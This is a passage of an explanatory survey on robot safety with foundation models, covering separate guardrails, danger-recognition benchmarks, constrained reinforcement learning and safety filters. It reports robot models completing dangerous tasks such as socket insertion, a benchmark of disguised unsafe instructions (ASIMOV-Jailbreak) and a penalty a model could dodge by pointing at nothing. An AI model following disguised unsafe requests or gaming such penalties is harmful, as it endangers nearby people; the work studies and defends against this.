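Developers therefore turn to foundation models, large networks that have learned much of this common sense from broad data such as text and images. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the safety of robots that use such models into three kinds. *Action safety* means the movement stays within physical limits, so the arm doesn't hit the person receiving the knife. *Decision safety* means the behaviour suits the situation, so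 the robot offers the handle first and never hands a knife to a toddler. *Human-centred safety* means people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy. Someone who can't tell when the robot will let go may grab at the blade, even if the handover is otherwise correct.

### Separate safeguards or a safer model

Kim and colleagues argue that safeguards must be separate from the model that controls the robot, mainly because a model can be wrong about a situation unlike its training data. If the model is the only protection, nothing stops the resulting command. Real-world datasets also contain few catastrophic failures to learn from. A separate safeguard can be tested and updated without retraining the robot's main model.

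They also want to divide the safeguard into parts, because no single mechanism covers all three kinds of safety. A filter that prevents collisions has no information about which objects are dangerous to hand over, while a large model that can identify those objects may be too slow to prevent a collision. In their design, monitors assess the robot's perception, plans and commands. A *decision gate* then rejects unsuitable plans, and an *action gate* corrects or blocks unsafe commands just before they reach the motors.

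The two gates have to work together. Kim and colleagues describe a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child enters the room. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop with the pan still in its hand. In their design, the danger instead makes the action gate enforce a larger distance, for example 1.0 metre rather than 0.3, and the robot slows down and takes the pan elsewhere.

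This is an argument supported by worked examples, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in it. Judging a plan may require a foundation model, which could make the same mistakes as the model it checks if both learned from much the same data.

The opposing case is that safety should be part of the model's training. A model that has learned to avoid danger can choose a good plan from the start, whereas a gate can only reject bad ones. A separate judge also needs much of the same understanding of the scene, so it adds computation and delay but may not add knowledge. Kim and colleagues accept that training chatbots on human feedback has considerably reduced undesirable outputs, but they reply that better typical behaviour doesn't replace a barrier that the model cannot bypass.

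*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models (VLAs), large models that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Each dangerous task was paired with a safe one that required nearly the same movement, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot instead of a power socket. The team further trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks. As the models improved at these, they also completed more of the dangerous tasks, although this training included no dangerous instructions. In tests on a real robot arm, which used harmless stand-ins such as a soft mannequin for a baby, one of the models completed 46.0 percent of the safe tasks and 39.6 percent of the dangerous ones. The VLAs learned from demonstrations, without a reward, so a policy can become competent but unsafe even when no badly chosen reward is involved.

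The first remedy was a separate model that checked the instruction and camera image and could make the robot hold still. It detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but none of the threats to property, such as throwing away someone's valuables. Averaged across the seven hazard categories, it caught 77 percent of dangerous tasks and wrongly flagged 10 percent of safe ones.

The second remedy was to add demonstrations in which the arm starts a dangerous task and then withdraws. On the real arm, dangerous completions fell from 39.6 to 0.4 percent, or two in 500 trials, and performance on safe tasks hardly changed. This is strong evidence for training safety into the model, at least for familiar dangers. But the new demonstrations came from the same scenario templates as the tests. In simulation, the remaining failures occurred mostly where safe and dangerous instructions were very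 similar, which suggests that the models had partly learned surface patterns.

Combining the retrained model with a separate judge would probably work better than using either alone. In simulation, the retrained model still completed 4 percent of dangerous tasks. If the judge missed 23 percent of those, about 0.9 percent would get through. This assumes that the two fail independently. If they fail on the same tasks, the judge would catch none of the dangerous tasks that the model completes. Penn Engineering's researchers also favour combining explicit rules, checks at several stages and training data about safety.

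### Testing whether models recognise danger

Both approaches depend on a model that recognises danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, measured this ability with ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark from Google DeepMind. It has three parts:

- **Injury:** 319 written scenarios derived from US hospital reports, such as a three-year-old with a grandmother's pill in his mouth. The model chooses the most likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action.
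- **Video:** 287 AI-generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds. The model judges the risk and gives the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury.
- **Constraints:** 164 images, each with a rule about the robot's body, such as a maximum load of 20 kg. The model points to the objects that the robot may handle.

People supplied the correct answers, and the team dropped cases where these people disagreed too much. This makes the scores more reliable, but it removes ambiguous situations that a real robot would still have to handle.

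GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, leading models of September 2025, identified the most likely injury in 92.3 percent of the written scenarios on average. The best models scored only 74 percent when judging whether an action was safe. Models were less accurate on video than on text, with a gap of 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 percent for GPT-5. On the constraints test, the models broke the rule in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. They were evidently better at identifying how people get hurt than at judging what a particular gripper can hold. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse.

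Jindal and colleagues then trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 further examples, first with correct answers and reasoning, then with RL that included a penalty for pointing at a forbidden object. It had a lower violation rate than all the major models they compared. A model could avoid this penalty by pointing at nothing, but this model's general pointing accuracy did not change significantly. The training and test images came from the same process, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar kinds of rules.

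More recent tests evaluate models in roles closer to controlling a robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the vision-language-action model (VLA) that moves the robot, and whether it asks a person for help when uncertain. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) evaluates eight VLAs on physical safety, and *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 66 basic scenarios, including misleading instructions and obstructed views.

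In November 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of hundreds of instructions that disguise unsafe requests. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, which supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for an earlier model. The company also reported a 43 percent increase in tasks completed safely when people were nearby. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. The second is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20 to 29 percent or from 60 to 86.

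A correct answer on a test such as ASIMOV-2.0 shows that a model can recognise a danger when asked about a scene, but not that this knowledge affects the robot's movements. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the separate judge recognised every electrical hazard, while VLAs trained only on safe tasks inserted objects into sockets. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on movements can suppress or bypass a model's knowledge of danger. Their evidence is indirect, because the judge was a different model from the VLAs.

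The timing of an intervention also matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to intervene was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and the warehouse robot travels more than a metre in that time. The camera image may also be worse in practice than in the test. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that in tests by Robocurve, robots exceeded an accepted level of risk in 27 percent of trials, and in 88 percent when researchers blurred the camera images.

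Tests of behaviour can also mislead, because a clumsy robot may fail at a dangerous task without having refused it. When Chen and colleagues told VLAs to insert an object into a power socket, one model succeeded in 34 percent of trials and another in 36 percent. The first model would look slightly safer if only completed accidents were counted, even though it reached the point just before the harm in 62 percent of trials, compared with 46 percent for the second.

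Even when a robot behaves well in a test, someone still has to decide the rules for the site where it will work. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic does not address what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site. For example, whether the warehouse robot may carry solvents past the staff canteen depends on the building's ventilation and fire doors, which no general benchmark covers.

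## Training a controller under safety constraints

Once a team has defined which states are unsafe, it can count how often the policy enters them and train the policy to keep that count within a limit. The team no longer has to set a penalty by hand, but somebody still has to choose the limit.

### A budget for unsafe steps

A CMDP adds a budget $d$ for the costs $c_t$ to the usual goal of a high return. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ that solves

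$$\max_\pi \; E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. If a problem has few states and known dynamics, a standard technique called linear programming finds the best policy exactly. That policy may have to choose at random. Suppose the warehouse robot's short route brings it within a metre of workers for four time steps, and the detour never does. If the budget is an average of two such steps per trip, without discounting, the best policy takes the short route at random on half its trips.

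A robot with cameras has too many states for linear programming. Engineers train a network instead and need a way to include the budget in its training.

### Adjusting the price of a violation

The Lagrangian method is the usual choice. It puts a price $\lambda$, called the multiplier, on each point of cost and trains the policy on $r - \lambda c$. A fixed penalty in the reward would look the same, but here the algorithm keeps changing the price. After each round of training it measures the policy's average cost $\hat{J}_c$ and sets

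$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. It can't drop below zero, because a negative price would reward violations.

In the warehouse, the short route earns 13.4 points and the detour 4.9. At $\lambda = 2$, the short route is worth $13.4 - 2 \times 4 = 5.4$ points, so the policy takes it and incurs a cost of 4 against a budget of 2. With a step size of 0.1, the new multiplier is $2 + 0.1 \times (4 - 2) = 2.2$. This reduces the short route's value to 4.6 points, so the policy switches to the detour. The detour has zero cost, so the multiplier returns to 2.0 and the policy switches back to the short route.

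Over many rounds this robot averages two unsafe steps per trip, exactly as the budget requires, but the policy the team saves at the end either exceeds the budget or is slower than it needs to be. Real networks change more gradually, and a smaller step size dampens the swings, though the policy then stays over budget for longer before the penalty is high enough to correct it. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists oscillation and sensitivity to such settings among the method's well-known weaknesses. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that most CMDP algorithms ensure safety only once training has converged, and may violate the constraint until then.

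Some alternatives avoid the multiplier. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) mentions CRPO, which alternates between updates that raise reward and updates that lower cost. Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to the state so that the policy can act more carefully when little is left.

### Limiting each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep the policy within budget after every update. It estimates how a small change in the network's weights would affect reward and cost, then picks the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within $d$. These estimates are reliable only for small changes, so CPO also limits how far the new policy's action probabilities may move from the old ones. If the policy is over budget and no permitted change would bring it back, that update aims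 only to lower the cost.

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far an update can overshoot:

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2m}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $m$ is the permitted size of the update, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice causes in any state. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the permitted overshoot is about 140 points. But if the cost is at most one point per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. CPO's practical value therefore depends on how accurate its estimates are.

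### Learned safety critics

A safety critic is a network that predicts how dangerous a situation will become. Some critics predict future cost. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SORL, a method whose critic estimates the probability of a later failure. SORL uses this estimate to steer training towards safer exploration and recovery.

Tayal and Nambi's critic instead estimates whether the robot can still avoid a violation. Let $\ell(s)$ be the safety margin in state $s$, for example the distance to the nearest person minus one metre. The value of a state is the worst margin that will occur under the best possible policy, with later margins discounted:

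$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \ell(s_t)$$

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second towards a worker standing still 1.5 metres away, with no room to steer around him. The current margin is half a metre. But with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, the robot needs 1.05 metres to stop, which leaves it 0.45 metres from the worker. The value is negative, so the violation is already unavoidable, even though a cost that counts only present violations would still be zero.

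Tayal and Nambi use the critic during training to determine what the policy learns from in each state. Where the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, the policy learns only from the task reward. In all other states, the policy learns only to raise the critic's value, so the two goals never conflict in the same state. The formula gives an exact boundary only if the value function is exact, and a trained critic can be wrong. The critic also needs experience close to the boundary, which Tayal and Nambi acknowledge is hard to obtain if unsafe events are very rare.

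### What an average leaves open

The usual budget is an average, so a policy can meet it despite a rare but severe violation, as with the robot that spent 200 steps pressed against a worker. Under a budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, a policy complies if it has 25 in every episode, or if it has 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and none in the rest, though other measures distinguish the two cases.

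| Measure | 25 unsafe steps in every episode | 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe steps | 25 | 25 |
| Episodes without a violation | 0% | 97.5% |
| Average in the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |

The second row corresponds to a *probabilistic constraint*, which requires a whole episode to be free of violations with probability at least $1 - \delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the second policy passes and the first fails. The third row gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk-sensitive measure that averages only the worst cases. With a CVaR limit of 25, the first policy passes and the second fails.

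The right measure depends on the harm. An engineer needs the probabilistic constraint if any contact with a person is unacceptable. CVaR is more useful if brief violations do little damage but long ones do a lot, as with an overheating motor. But CVaR takes many test episodes to estimate, because the worst 1 percent of 1,000 episodes is only ten.

An ordinary budget on the expected number of unsafe steps can enforce a probabilistic constraint if it is small enough. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees that at least 95 percent of episodes contain none. However, this budget is stricter than the guarantee requires. It rules out the second policy in the table, which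 averages 25 unsafe steps per episode, 500 times the budget, even though 97.5 percent of its episodes contain none.

Discounting weakens the result because late violations hardly count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the discounted cost. Mestres and colleagues derive a correction for this. For a 500-step episode with the same $\gamma$, it turns a nominal 1 percent limit on the probability of a violation into a guarantee of only about 30 percent. Designers can compensate by tightening the budget, but this makes the policy more cautious again.

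### Exploring from a known safe policy

Training on a physical robot requires safeguards even before the policy works well. Safe exploration methods start from a policy that is already safe, usually a slow and cautious one, and explore beyond it only where they can predict the consequences.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, called SOOPER. The cautious starting policy, or *prior*, can come from a simulator or from recorded data. SOOPER also trains several networks to predict how the robot will move. Their predictions differ more where they had less training data, so SOOPER uses the difference as a measure of uncertainty.

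Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a forecast of the further cost if the robot takes that action and the prior policy then takes over. The forecast includes a margin for uncertainty. If the budget is 25, the cost so far is 10 and the forecast is 12, the total of 22 is within budget and the new policy may act. In a less familiar part of the floor, a larger margin might raise the forecast to 17. The total of 27 would then exceed the budget, so the prior policy would act instead.

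The new policy trains mostly inside the learned model, where a crash does no damage. An imagined run ends as soon as the prior would have to take over, and the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. It can do better only by finding a more rewarding route that stays within the budget. A bonus for uncertain states encourages it to visit states where new data would help. The real robot collects that data under the switching rule. The data reduces the uncertainty, and therefore the surcharge, so the new policy can act in more places.

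Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this procedure stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the real dynamics stay within the model's error bounds and that the prior is safe under every model consistent with the initial knowledge. A prior from a simulator that overestimates the floor's grip could violate the second assumption.

SOOPER kept the average cost within budget throughout training on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior had trained under. It also worked from camera images on a task that required swinging up a pendulum on a cart without entering a forbidden zone. SOOPER was also tested on a real remote-controlled race car, which ran at 60 control steps per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five repetitions, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the prior's reward and stayed within its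 cost budget during training.

Vignola and colleagues object that penalties can make a robot too cautious and that exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their method, SBSRL, samples a set of possible dynamics models and requires the policy to stay within the safety budget in every one. SBSRL replaces the bonus with a minimum amount of uncertainty the robot must encounter in each episode. If the most rewarding policy already provides enough new information, the robot follows it. Exploration stops once no safe policy can reach the minimum, at which point there is little left to learn.

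The guarantee requires at least one sampled model to be close to the real machine. If each sample has a probability $p$ of being close, then 95 percent confidence takes

$$M \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. The probability $p$ shrinks rapidly as the number of state variables grows. If a sample had a 10 percent chance of being close in each variable, four variables would require about 30,000 samples and ten would require 30 billion. Vignola and colleagues describe their bound as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

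In two simulated pendulum tasks, SBSRL stayed within budget in every training episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model violated the constraint in both tasks, which is good evidence that accounting for uncertainty matters. The team also trained a race car three times, starting from recorded real drives. SBSRL improved on the initial policy and stayed within budget, while a version that relied on the average cost estimate had higher costs.

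In the race-car experiment, the cost was the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions with the obstacle. A budget on that energy can permit light bumps, which is reasonable when a toy car hits a tyre but not when a loaded vehicle hits a worker's leg. Both methods guarantee a limit only on the expected total cost, and both teams list constraints on individual states as future work. The methods also rely on resetting the robot between episodes, which a robot learning on a working warehouse floor could not count on.

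### From Safety Gym to humanoids and drones

For several years, most comparisons of constrained training used Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019. Simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, and the original experiments used the safety budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Lagrangian methods stayed closer to this limit than CPO, whose approximation errors often left it over budget. In 2023, a team at Peking University released a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, which added tasks with camera images and tasks with several robots. These suites let researchers compare algorithms under identical conditions, but their hazards are simple shapes in a simulator that reports every violation.

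In November 2026, Mestres and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology went further, using a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. Their algorithm, RSGF-RL, lets each update raise the predicted cost by at most a fixed fraction of the remaining budget. If that fraction is a tenth and the predicted cost is 10 points under its limit, an update can raise it by at most one point. At the limit the predicted cost cannot rise, and above the limit it has to fall.

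The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl in simulation, with a separate policy for each task. When walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, lean no more than about 20 degrees sideways and 29 degrees forwards or backwards, and keep its centre of pressure within the area supported by its feet. When squatting, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres high. When crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 0.2 metres, a limit the team gradually lowered from 0.3 metres.

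RSGF-RL violated the walking limits in substantially fewer episodes than PPO, a standard RL algorithm without constraints, and eventually reached comparable rewards. On the squatting task, it was safer than both CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. It also performed better than CPO and as well as the Lagrangian version. PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL, so the main advantage of RSGF-RL was that it didn't require a search for the right penalty. In the drone task, where the drone had to fly between changing targets while some obstacles moved towards it, stronger penalties made ordinary PPO training unstable.

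The team then transferred the policies to the physical robots without further training. The drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These demonstrations show that constrained training can produce policies that work on real hardware, but the published comparisons of violation rates come from simulation. The humanoid's constraints concern its own posture and include no rule about people nearby.

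Mestres and colleagues also prove limits on how far the policy can exceed its constraint during training, but they say that some of the proof's assumptions do not hold in their experiments. One assumption is that each update uses enough episodes, and the number required grows with the number of weights in the network. For a network with 100,000 weights, the formula requires about 400 million episodes per update if each component of the gradient estimate lies between −1 and 1, the tolerated error is 0.1 and the permitted failure probability is one in a thousand. The training algorithm also uses estimates with systematic errors that the team cannot bound tightly.

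The team describes the resulting guarantees as loose compared with the safety achieved in tests, but an operator who needs assurance about an untested situation can't rely on the test results. The team also had to give up the direct form of the probabilistic constraint because it tended to stall learning. That form gives the algorithm only one yes-or-no signal per episode, whereas the version they used assigns a cost to every step.

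### Constraints on vision-language-action models

VLAs first learn skills from large amounts of data, so constrained training usually comes afterwards. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the CMDP and the Lagrangian method to such a model. They defined unsafe behaviours, created situations that provoke them, trained the model under a cost limit and tested it in further scenarios. In their environment, Safety-CHORES, a simulated mobile robot moves through homes and fetches objects. *SafeVLA* reports that the cost of violations fell by 83.58 percent compared with the previous best method, while task success rose slightly.

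Tayal and Nambi later compared SafeVLA with their own method, ShieldVLA, over 200 test episodes per task. They counted an episode as a success only if the robot completed the task without any violations.

| Training | Safe successes, navigation | Average cost, navigation | Safe successes, fetching | Average cost, fetching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 45% | 13.2 | 15% | 14.1 |
| SafeVLA | 59% | 1.82 | 34% | 8.98 |
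| ShieldVLA | 68% | 1.44 | 49% | 5.50 |

SafeVLA cut the safety cost by 86 percent in navigation but only 36 percent in fetching, where the robot also has to handle an object. Even ShieldVLA completed fewer than half the fetching tasks safely. ShieldVLA's cost was reportedly 57 percent lower than SafeVLA's on average across five environments, but that figure looks too high. The published results give about 47 percent if each environment counts equally.

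Tayal and Nambi tested the benefit of the critic's switch on a wheeled robot in a cluttered room by keeping the same critic but using it as a Lagrangian penalty in every state. Safe successes fell from 54 to 33 percent and the average cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8. The critic had been trained on ratings from a vision-language model, which judged the danger in each camera image by factors such as closeness to an obstacle and room to manoeuvre. Replacing these ratings with a plain collision signal reduced the cost to 2.8 but cut safe successes to 31 percent. Safety and performance therefore still trade off, even though the two goals no longer compete within a state.

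Newer test suites also show how much safety results depend on the definition of cost. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) notes that SafeVLA's cost is specific to Safety-CHORES. The benchmark instead measures the depth of the worst violation, not a running total. A robot that comes 2 cm too close for 50 steps has the same total as one that comes 50 cm too close for two steps, but the second is far more likely to hit someone. In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, the tested policies completed their task unsafely in 6 to 12 percent of runs, and both failed and behaved unsafely in 15 to 37 percent. More capable policies were not consistently less safe.

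Constrained training of VLAs still takes place mostly in simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the hand-built simulator with a learned model that predicts the results of the robot's actions, and trains the policy on these predictions and their safety costs. Errors in the learned model can then carry over to the policy. Changes in a room's appearance can also make a policy less safe. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colours and lighting in the wheeled robot's room, SafeVLA's average cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7 and ShieldVLA's from 6.9 to 10.7. They have not yet validated ShieldVLA on a physical robot.

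## Filters that correct unsafe commands

A policy trained under constraints still sends its commands straight to the motors, including the occasional bad one. A safety filter sits between the two. At each time step the policy proposes a command, the filter predicts its consequences, and the machine receives the closest command that keeps it safe:

$$a_{\text{sent}} = \arg\min_{a} \|a - a_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } a \text{ being safe in state } s$$

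If a proposed command is safe, it passes through unchanged. The hard part is working out which commands are safe. As with Tayal and Nambi's critic, a command counts as safe if the machine can still avoid every later violation after carrying it out.

### A control barrier function at a wall

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

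$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

Suppose a robot at distance $x$ from a wall must stay 0.5 metres away, so $h = x - 0.5$. The rate of change of $h$ is minus the approach speed $v$, and the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha\,(x - 0.5)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away and up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away, and it may not come closer than 0.5 metres. If it starts 2 metres away and always approaches at the maximum allowed speed, it is still 7.5 cm from the 0.5-metre limit after three seconds, and in theory never reaches it.

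The filter restricts only motion towards the wall. At 1 metre from the wall, if the policy commands 1.2 metres per second towards it and 0.8 along it, the filter reduces the first speed to 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged. For a machine with many joints and many constraints, the filter finds the nearest permitted command by solving a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, at every time step.

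The example so far assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A robot that follows the cap has to decelerate at $\alpha v$, which for $\alpha = 1$ and a speed of 1.5 metres per second is 1.5 m/s², the most the warehouse robot's brakes can deliver. With $\alpha = 3$, the filter would allow full speed until the robot was 1 metre from the wall. The robot would then need 0.75 metres to stop, which would leave it 0.25 metres from the wall. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) describes the same problem for drones, where a barrier condition that works with unlimited acceleration may become impossible to meet with real motors.

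Sensor error and delay increase the required distance further. If the reading can be wrong by $e = 0.2$ metres and a command takes $\tau = 0.1$ seconds to have an effect, the robot can stop in time only if

$$x_{\text{measured}} \ge 0.5 + e + v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

| Allowance included | Distance needed at 1.5 m/s | Distance needed at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Required gap only | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
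| Plus braking at 1.5 m/s² | 1.25 m | 0.58 m |
| Plus sensor error of 0.2 m | 1.45 m | 0.78 m |
| Plus delay of 0.1 s | 1.60 m | 0.83 m |
| All of these, with braking halved by a wet floor | 2.35 m | 0.92 m |

The barrier condition needs the same allowances. If the filter subtracts 0.2 metres for sensor error and 0.15 for the distance the robot covers at top speed during the delay, the speed cap for $\alpha = 1$ becomes the reading minus 0.85. At a reading of 1 metre, the cap falls from 0.5 to 0.15 metres per second. This version also slows the robot earlier than the brakes require on a dry floor, starting at a reading of 2.35 metres when 1.60 would be enough.

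Many robots take acceleration or motor torque as their command, and these affect the distance only indirectly, by changing the speed. The filter then needs a condition that covers both distance and speed. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use one for the joints of an arm and a humanoid. Applied to the wall, its simplest version limits the acceleration $a$ towards the wall to

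$$a \le -\lambda v + \frac{\lambda^2}{4}(x - 0.5)$$

With $\lambda = 4$ per second, a robot 2 metres away and moving at 1.5 metres per second may hold its speed but not increase it. If it follows this limit for the rest of its approach, it has to brake at up to 1.1 m/s², which is possible on the dry floor but not on the wet one.

The chain is even longer for drones. Motor torque changes how fast the drone rotates, the rotation changes its tilt, the tilt changes its acceleration, and the acceleration changes its speed and then its position. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses fourth-order functions for this reason.

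### Predicting further ahead

A CBF filter needs a suitable function $h$, which is difficult to find for complicated machines and moving obstacles. A predictive safety filter instead accepts a command only if it can find a sequence of further commands that keeps the machine within its limits and ends in a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still.

Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and the filter runs every 0.1 seconds, with no sensor error or delay. When the robot is 1.5 metres from the wall, one more step at full speed would take it to 1.35 metres, and full braking from there would stop it at 0.60 metres. The filter accepts the command and stores the braking plan. At 1.35 metres, another full-speed step would lead to a stop at 0.45 metres, which is too close, so the filter looks for the command closest to the original that still leaves an escape.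 If it finds none, the robot carries out the stored plan and stops at 0.60 metres.

This filter lets the robot keep its speed for longer than the CBF with $\alpha = 1$, but it must solve a larger optimisation problem at each step. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) adds that versions which allow for disturbances are often limited to linear models when the machine is fast. Moving obstacles are also difficult, because a stopping place that is safe now may not be safe when a forklift arrives.

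Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate every place that the robot and moving obstacles could occupy during the robot's next step and the stop that follows, allowing for measurement error and delay. If the robot and the obstacles could never be in the same place at the same time, the robot may take the step. Otherwise it carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed this check.

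Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the set of states from which a machine can still stay safe, even against the worst disturbance within a stated bound. For each state, it computes the smallest safety margin under the best possible control, which is the quantity that Tayal and Nambi's critic estimates. In the wall example, with no disturbances, the robot can stay safe if $v^2/2a \le x - 0.5$. A filter can then allow any command while the robot is well inside this set and has to intervene only at its edge.

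Most machines have no such formula, so a computer calculates the margin at every point of a grid. With 100 grid values per variable, each additional variable multiplies the number of points by 100, so the computation grows exponentially. The wall problem has two variables and needs 10,000 points. A vehicle described by its position on the floor, heading and speed has four and needs 100 million. A drone with 12 would need $10^{24}$. The two methods of this kind in Krasowski and colleagues' survey were tested on drones that could move in only one dimension, and one was also tested on a cart balancing a pole.

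Shields apply the same idea to systems with separate, countable states, such as a robot moving between squares on a floor plan. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2018. Engineers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, such as "never enter an aisle while someone is in it". A program translates the rules into an automaton, a diagram of states and permitted transitions, and checks which actions could lead to a violation. The shield replaces any such action before the machine carries it out.

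The rules can describe behaviour over time, which is hard to express as a distance. But the number of states grows quickly. On a floor of 400 squares, one robot and one worker can be in 160,000 combinations of positions, and a second worker raises this to 64 million. Krasowski and colleagues consider the method suitable only for small systems, since the computation needed to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states.

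### Masking, replacing and projecting

The way a filter corrects actions during training also affects what the policy learns. Suppose the policy would choose a speed of 1.2 metres per second when the robot is 1 metre from the wall, where the cap is 0.5 metres per second.

- **Masking** removes unsafe speeds from the policy's options, so it can choose only 0.5 or less.
- **Replacing** swaps the unsafe speed for another safe one, either chosen at random, such as 0.2, or fixed in advance, such as zero.
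- **Projecting** changes the speed to the nearest safe value, 0.5.

Projection makes the robot try the edge of the safe range far more often than the middle, because it moves every unsafe proposal there. Random replacement spreads these trials evenly over the safe range, which increases exploration but makes less use of what the policy has already learned. Masking does not change the exploration strategy, but the filter has to calculate the whole set of safe actions in advance, which is easy for a short list of actions and difficult for continuous commands. Krasowski and colleagues' version of masking for continuous commands works only if the safe set is a box centred on the middle of the full range.

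They compared the three approaches on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, using five RL algorithms with ten training runs each. Every filtered version avoided all violations, while the unfiltered policies still committed some after training had converged. The simulated disturbances stayed within the bounds assumed by the filter, so the results confirm that the methods work as designed but provide little evidence about real machines. In the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution.

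Designers also have to choose whether the algorithm learns from the action the policy proposed or the one the machine carried out. Learning from the executed action helped when the filter used projection but hurt when it used replacement, probably because a replacement action is often unlike anything the policy would have chosen. The best results came from recording the proposed action and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened.

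The size of this penalty is again hard to choose. In one of Thumm and colleagues' tasks, where a simulated robot has to press buttons, a penalty of 0.01 did not reduce interventions. At 0.1, the robot learned to avoid triggering the shield above all else and performed much worse. The team instead checks each proposed action for its full duration and, if it would probably trigger an emergency stop, replaces it beforehand with an action that would not. The shield remains active, so a poor replacement cannot make the robot unsafe.

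Researchers disagree about whether to use filters in training. Muraccioli and colleagues do not, partly because strict limits can restrict exploration and partly because users may need new constraints after the policy is finished. *CBF-RL* (2025) argues that a policy with a permanent filter may never learn the constraint. Its method filters actions and adds a reward for safety during training, then removes the filter. A humanoid trained this way climbed stairs without the filter.

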